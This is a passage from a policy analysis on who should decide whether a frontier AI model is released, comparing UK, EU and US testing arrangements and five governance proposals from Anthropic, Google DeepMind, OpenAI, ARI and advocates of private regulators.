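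AISI uses the money to build its own tests, including its simulated network attacks. Some companies also let it examine the protections around a model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI non-public information and versions of its systems with some safeguards removed, so that the testers could look for ways to get biological weapons advice. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to technical fixes.

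AISI does more than check a company's paperwork, but it can respond to a bad result only by telling the company, warning ministers and other governments, or publishing what its agreement allows. Companies have reasons to listen, because they get expert testing they would otherwise have to pay for and a public warning could embarrass them. But a company facing strong competition might release the model anyway.

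AISI also depends on access to American models, which the US government can cut off. The June 12 directive covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it barred British government testers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security notes that several allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". If the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, AISI could lose early access even when it and the developer both want the test.

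### The EU has powers but mostly starts from company reports

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. Officials may therefore hear about a model well before its launch. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must also send the Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they put it on the European market, but they don't have to wait for a reply before releasing it.

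Most of the time, then, the AI Office receives the company's own results. If it isn't satisfied, the Act lets the Commission go further:

- It can demand documents and information, including the records behind a company's tests.
- If these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
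- It can require the company to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns.
- It can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine under the Act, but it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. This lets people outside both the company and the Commission prompt an investigation, though they can't order one.

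The Act's safeguards for companies also slow the Commission down. It has to consult a board of national representatives before it runs an evaluation, and it must give reasons when it asks for access. A company could release a model before these steps are finished. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and their value will depend on how willing it is to use them against large American companies.

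| Arrangement | Who does the testing | What officials can do about a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI runs its own tests | Tell the company and other agencies, or publish the result |
| The June 2026 framework | The government runs a classified cyber benchmark, but the rest of the process is secret | Ask the company to delay or limit the release |
| US export controls | Nobody has to run a test | Cut off foreigners' access, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide |
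| UK AI Security Institute | AISI runs its own tests of models and safeguards | Tell the company, warn other officials, or publish the result |
| EU AI Office | The company tests and reports, and the Office can check the records or evaluate the model | Require fixes, restrict or recall the model, and seek fines |

### What governments can and can't do better than private auditors

Governments know some things that private auditors can't. The NSA sees how foreign hackers work and which defenses they get through, so it can judge whether a new hacking technique from a model would matter in a real attack. The government's advantage is even greater for nuclear weapons, because much of what a tester would need to know is secret by law. A private evaluator could ask a model for weapon designs but might have no way to tell whether the answers were right.

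A government can also act quickly and compel a company to obey. METR can publish a critical report, but the Commerce Department made two models unavailable worldwide in a day. That speed would be extremely valuable if a model really were about to enable a catastrophe.

The government's speed also makes its mistakes more harmful. It acted against Fable 5 before holding the technical meetings. If Anthropic was right that other models posed the same risk, its customers lost access for more than two weeks without becoming much safer. RANE adds that restrictions like these could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors win customers abroad.

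CAISI has few resources for preventing such mistakes. The computing credits that OpenAI gave METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, worth about $400,000, would equal 4% of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI has also lost staff and leaders. ABC News reports that the administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also running CAISI. The NSA's classified work may have far more money, but it doesn't cover biology, and its findings aren't public.

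CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI cannot block a release, so publicity was one of the few ways it could put pressure on a company. Now it can only try to persuade the developer or other officials in private.

CAISI is also becoming less independent of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, to work under Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason for the move. Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money,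 which is a reasonable hope given its budget.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that are inconvenient for the industry. An administration could also exaggerate a finding about a company it dislikes. CAISI's mandate adds to the problem, because CAISI is supposed to test American models for danger while also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. An official who has told other countries that their rules are excessive may not want to publish evidence that an American model is unsafe.

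Like private auditors, AISI and CAISI need a company's permission to test its next model before release. The AI Office can insist on access, but so far it has much less experience testing frontier models than AISI does.

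## Who should have the final say over a model's release?

No American law settles what happens when testers think a model is too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees. Five plans would fill this gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind published theirs in June and July 2026, and ARI followed in August. The fifth, an older idea, would have private regulators compete for companies' business.

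### Anthropic: an agency that can block a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. In the June essay that set out Anthropic's position, he proposes that qualified outsiders test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

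Amodei used to prefer transparency laws, but he thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious than the comparison with airplanes suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Under the framework, each developer regularly hires an independent evaluator, and a government agency can seek a remedy in four situations:

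- The company hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards on.

The remedies are fines, a ban on releasing more models until the company fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents all this as a set of options and says legislators could start with something lighter.

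According to the full text, the rules would cover only developers that exceed the computing threshold and at least one of the two financial thresholds, so a startup that spent $14 million on a training run would be exempt.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets outsiders review them, so these rules would burden it less than a rival that does neither. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai adds that the proposals help Anthropic gain credibility with investors.

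### Google DeepMind: an industry body under federal supervision

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

At first, frontier developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

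This plan deals better than the others with the shortage of expert testers. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a hundred would cost ten times CAISI's budget. Congress could let an ordinary agency pay such salaries, but Thomas doubts that it would, whereas Congress has repeatedly given industry bodies this kind of freedom over pay. A voluntary start would also let the body make its early mistakes before it had the power to keep a product off the market.

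Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* makes a similar proposal and also cites the industry body that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid. Hassabis told Axios that he ideally wanted the new body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering the idea. A draft executive order then circulated but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

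Google can easily afford the fees and would have a say in the rules, which could also cover the foreign and open models that compete with its paid ones. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the subtler criticism that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

### OpenAI: officials advise and the company decides

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it responded.

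Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically examine other matters, including powerful models a company uses only internally and its progress in automating AI research.

OpenAI's plan would give the least responsibility to CAISI, which isn't ready for much. The agency is small, has lost several leaders, and doesn't yet have tests that can reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Publishing its advice would put some pressure on developers without giving the agency a veto it might use badly.

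But OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with leaving every release decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of what the plan needs doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in the plan, since it would keep control of its launches and get a single set of national rules.

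### ARI: government standards and government examiners

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the margin of safety it accepts. Government examiners would test models and inspect each company's practices, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers might later take over some compliance checks, but only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate.

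ARI argues that public safety shouldn't rest on private checkers, because they may always be too few or too dependent on the companies. Its plan would work even if no good market in auditors ever developed. The plan would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

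The plan's main weakness is that it needs a large expert staff from the start. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. That might help, but the government would still compete with the companies for the same people.

### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) would require companies to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice. The government would license these regulators and supervise the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make such oversight voluntary. A developer that met a private regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Early versions of California's SB 813 offered developers a similar trade.

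Nobody knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so Ball would rather try several methods at once than rely on one agency. Private regulators could also use AI to invent cheaper and better ways of checking companies.

Developers might all pick the most lenient regulator. Ball argues that they would have a reason to avoid lax regulators, because if the government revoked a careless regulator's license, every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. But there are so few frontier developers that one regulator might certify half the industry. Officials might then hesitate to punish several careful companies for one regulator's mistake.

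Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amodei's essay lists competing private evaluators as an alternative to government testing. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.

### One disputed test under all five plans

Suppose a developer hands over a model for testing 30 days before its planned release. On day 20, testers report that the model broke into a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer objects that the network had no active defenders, and that the model's safeguards would stop most real attackers.

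| Plan | Who decides | On what standard | How fast | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The evaluator judges the risk, then the agency or a court chooses a remedy | Significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards | No fixed deadline | Fast review by a court |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | The company | Its own | Review starts up to 30 days before release | Not needed |
| Hassabis, mandatory stage | The standards body | Whether the model passes the body's tests | Not specified | Not specified |
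| OpenAI | The company, after CAISI's advice | Its own, with a public explanation | CAISI must meet a legal deadline | Not needed |
| ARI | The government | Federal standards and the company's own framework | Release waits until the dispute is over | Courts review emergency orders |
| Ball | The private regulator decides on the certificate, and the company on the release | The regulator's published standards | No fixed deadline | Not specified |

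Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could block a release only if the evaluator concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. One alarming test wouldn't be enough. One of Anthropic's proposed limits would also stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If the evaluator accepted the developer's argument about defenders, the agency couldn't act even if government hackers disagreed.

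The framework also doesn't clearly require the evaluator to finish before each release. It requires regular reviews of a company's risk reports, and the fourth violation it lists concerns models "as deployed". So a company might be able to launch on day 30 while the evaluator was still working. Amodei's essay suggests that he wants to prevent this, but a law would have to state the requirement explicitly.

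In Hassabis's voluntary stage, the developer can ignore the result. In the mandatory stage, it would presumably have to wait, because it needs a pass. Hassabis doesn't describe an appeal. In Thomas's proposal, staff and the company would first try to agree on a fix, and the company could appeal a formal ruling to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. This process is thorough but unlikely to finish within ten days.

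OpenAI's plan would give the developer the final say, since it could release the model on day 30 whatever CAISI recommended. The developer would have to publish CAISI's finding and its own response, which might worry customers and insurers. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

CAISI would have a good reason to want more time for testing. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Testers would need about 80 attempts to reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points.

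ARI would resolve the uncertainty the opposite way. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or release would stop until they settled it, with no time limit. If the danger fell outside the existing standards, senior officials could issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

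Under Ball's plan, the private regulator could withhold or revoke the certificate. The company could still release the model, at the risk of lawsuits if someone misused it. Hadfield and Clark's regulators might have the power to impose requirements, but a company that disliked those requirements could later switch to another regulator.

### Can an industry-funded body stay independent?

FINRA's record is a reason for doubt. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, while the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms that work on securities lawsuits,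 but Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss.

Hassabis wants most of the board to be independent. FINRA's board already has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, so a majority alone doesn't prevent these problems. Thomas would add several protections:

- New independent members would need the approval of both the industry members and the existing independent ones.
- The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power.
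- If the body failed to write an adequate rule, its government supervisor could write one instead.

The third is probably the most useful. The first lets the industry veto the people who are supposed to restrain it. Under the second, the payers are less separate from the developers than they appear, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models.

Thomas argues that companies will want the body to be strict with their rivals. Rivalry may keep the body strict about a rule that hurts one company more than the others, but it won't help with a rule that all of them dislike. A handful of developers can also agree on a weak standard much more easily than thousands of brokerages can.

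Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest a more thorough separation. Only non-industry money would fund the work of defining "safe", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutions and nonprofits would run the tests. The same multiyear agreement would cover funding and access to models, so a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This looks better than relying on board seats, though it would still need a source of non-industry money.

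An industry body could also stay voluntary. Hassabis gives no date or test for when its methods would count as proven, and the developers on the board could keep asking for more evidence. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio criticized the plan for being voluntary and called for independent audits of compliance and a clear path to mandatory rules. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, allows industry bodies a narrow role but thinks they can't replace public oversight. That seems right given the evidence from FINRA, at least for the decision to release a disputed model.

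### Could a president misuse the power to block?

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed how quickly officials can take a model off the market. A new agency might not be any more independent than the department. Thomas points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, therefore prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House.

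Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let companies challenge its decisions quickly in court. But the agency could also act if it found that an evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough. An administration could use this power to reject any evaluator that cleared a company it disliked. Publishing a fixed list of approved evaluators before the review started would make that harder.

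ARI's emergency power is broader, because it can stop development as well as release, but it has a time limit. Under ARI's rules, the June 12 order would have lapsed on June 15 unless the government had gone to court. Instead, Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for more than two weeks without any court ruling on the order. ARI's plan could still harm a company, because an order stays in force while the court considers it, but only for a fixed period.

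An industry body would be somewhat better protected, because the president couldn't fire its board. But in Thomas's version, the president controls a government agency that can veto new board members, change the rules and hear appeals.

OpenAI's plan gives CAISI no power to block a release, so CAISI could not misuse that power. Officials could still use export controls, as they did in June, unless Congress also restricted their use. This weakens the argument that giving the government no new powers is the safest choice. A narrow law that provides for a quick court hearing might restrain an administration more than the present situation does.

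### What should happen while the two sides argue?

The plans differ most on what happens if nobody has settled the dispute by day 30. OpenAI and Ball would let the release go ahead, while ARI would hold it back.

Delaying a model's release is worthwhile if p × s × D is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of the damage that the delay would prevent, D is the damage a dangerous release would do and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion and a dangerous release would do $50 billion of damage. If the delay would prevent all of the damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 2%. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay might prevent only a fifth of the damage, and the chance would have to be above 10%.

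Neither the company nor the government is well placed to decide alone whether a model should be released. The company bears much of the cost of a delay but might never pay for all the damage the model causes, so it will tend to release too early. Officials would be blamed for a disaster but wouldn't lose any sales during a delay, so they will tend to wait too long.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, adds that a model that helps attackers can also help the people defending hospitals and power grids, so a delay can leave them exposed too. One solution would be to give only trusted defenders access while the dispute continues. OpenAI's plan would allow this, but ARI's halt might not unless legislators added an exception.

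OpenAI's deadline would protect companies from an agency that never decides, which is a real danger given CAISI's budget, but it would also reward developers for handing over information slowly. The countdown could instead start once testers have everything they asked for. When it ended, the government would have to clear the model or ask a court to stop it. This deadline would also fix a flaw in ARI's plan, which gives the company a strong reason to settle but officials no reason to hurry.

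### Should federal rules replace state laws?

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that deal with the same frontier risks. Lehane argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to enforce and would take money away from safety work, especially at small companies. He also thinks states shouldn't run highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified information.

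Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework. OpenAI's plan would not meet that condition, because it gives the government no way to block a release. Even under a strong enough law, Anthropic would limit the override to the specific tasks Congress had taken on, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

ARI would leave state laws in place but let a company satisfy them by following an equally protective federal rule. States could still set stricter requirements. If California adopted the shutdown power its officials recommended in November, it could stop a model that federal examiners had cleared, so the federal government wouldn't necessarily have the final say.

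Lehane's argument about a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak for frameworks and audits, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are already similar and one good audit could serve all three states. The argument is much stronger for release decisions. Two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company might have to follow the stricter one across the country. The best case is therefore for a federal override that covers only the decision to release a model and the tests behind it. Congress would have to create a working federal review first, or it would remove the states' powers without replacing them.

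### Foreign and open models

None of the five plans could give an American institution control over what a Chinese company releases in China. Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model offered in the United States, wherever it came from, which could matter a great deal for businesses. Thomas would forbid cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the industry body had certified it, but an individual or a criminal group could still access the model from abroad.

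The financial thresholds create another gap. Anthropic's rules would exempt a foreign developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in yearly research spending, even if its model matched the best American ones. This could easily happen, since Kahn reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, almost equaled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. ARI's $100 million spending threshold would cover more of these companies, but only if they used ten times as much computing power as Anthropic's rules require.

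If the model in the day-20 dispute has open weights, the developer's claim that its safeguards would stop most attackers means little. As Ball notes, people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply. A later court victory for the government would also achieve little, since nobody can recall the copies. A rule that lets a company release a model when the testers miss their deadline is therefore much riskier for open models than for closed ones.

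Thomas would have the government keep a registry of open models that have passed its tests, and taxpayers would pay for the testing. Companies that offered a registered model to customers would have to declare that they hadn't weakened its safeguards. The registry would help honest businesses choose safe models, but someone planning an attack wouldn't consult it.

Holding back an American open model also does less good if a similar foreign one is already available. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change with later models. Hassabis told Axios in July that today's dangerous cyber abilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could appear in open models within 18 months. If he is right, blocking a release would mostly delay public access to these abilities.

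An agreement between countries could help. According to Thomas, Google's long-term solution is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept the others' decisions. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would trust an American body funded by the industry, and would reserve seats on it for them from the start. Kahn points out that even a widely accepted system wouldn't stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

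Anthropic and OpenAI also both want public investment in defenses. Anthropic's proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Some of this work would take years, so it would have to start well before anyone knew which model it was needed for.
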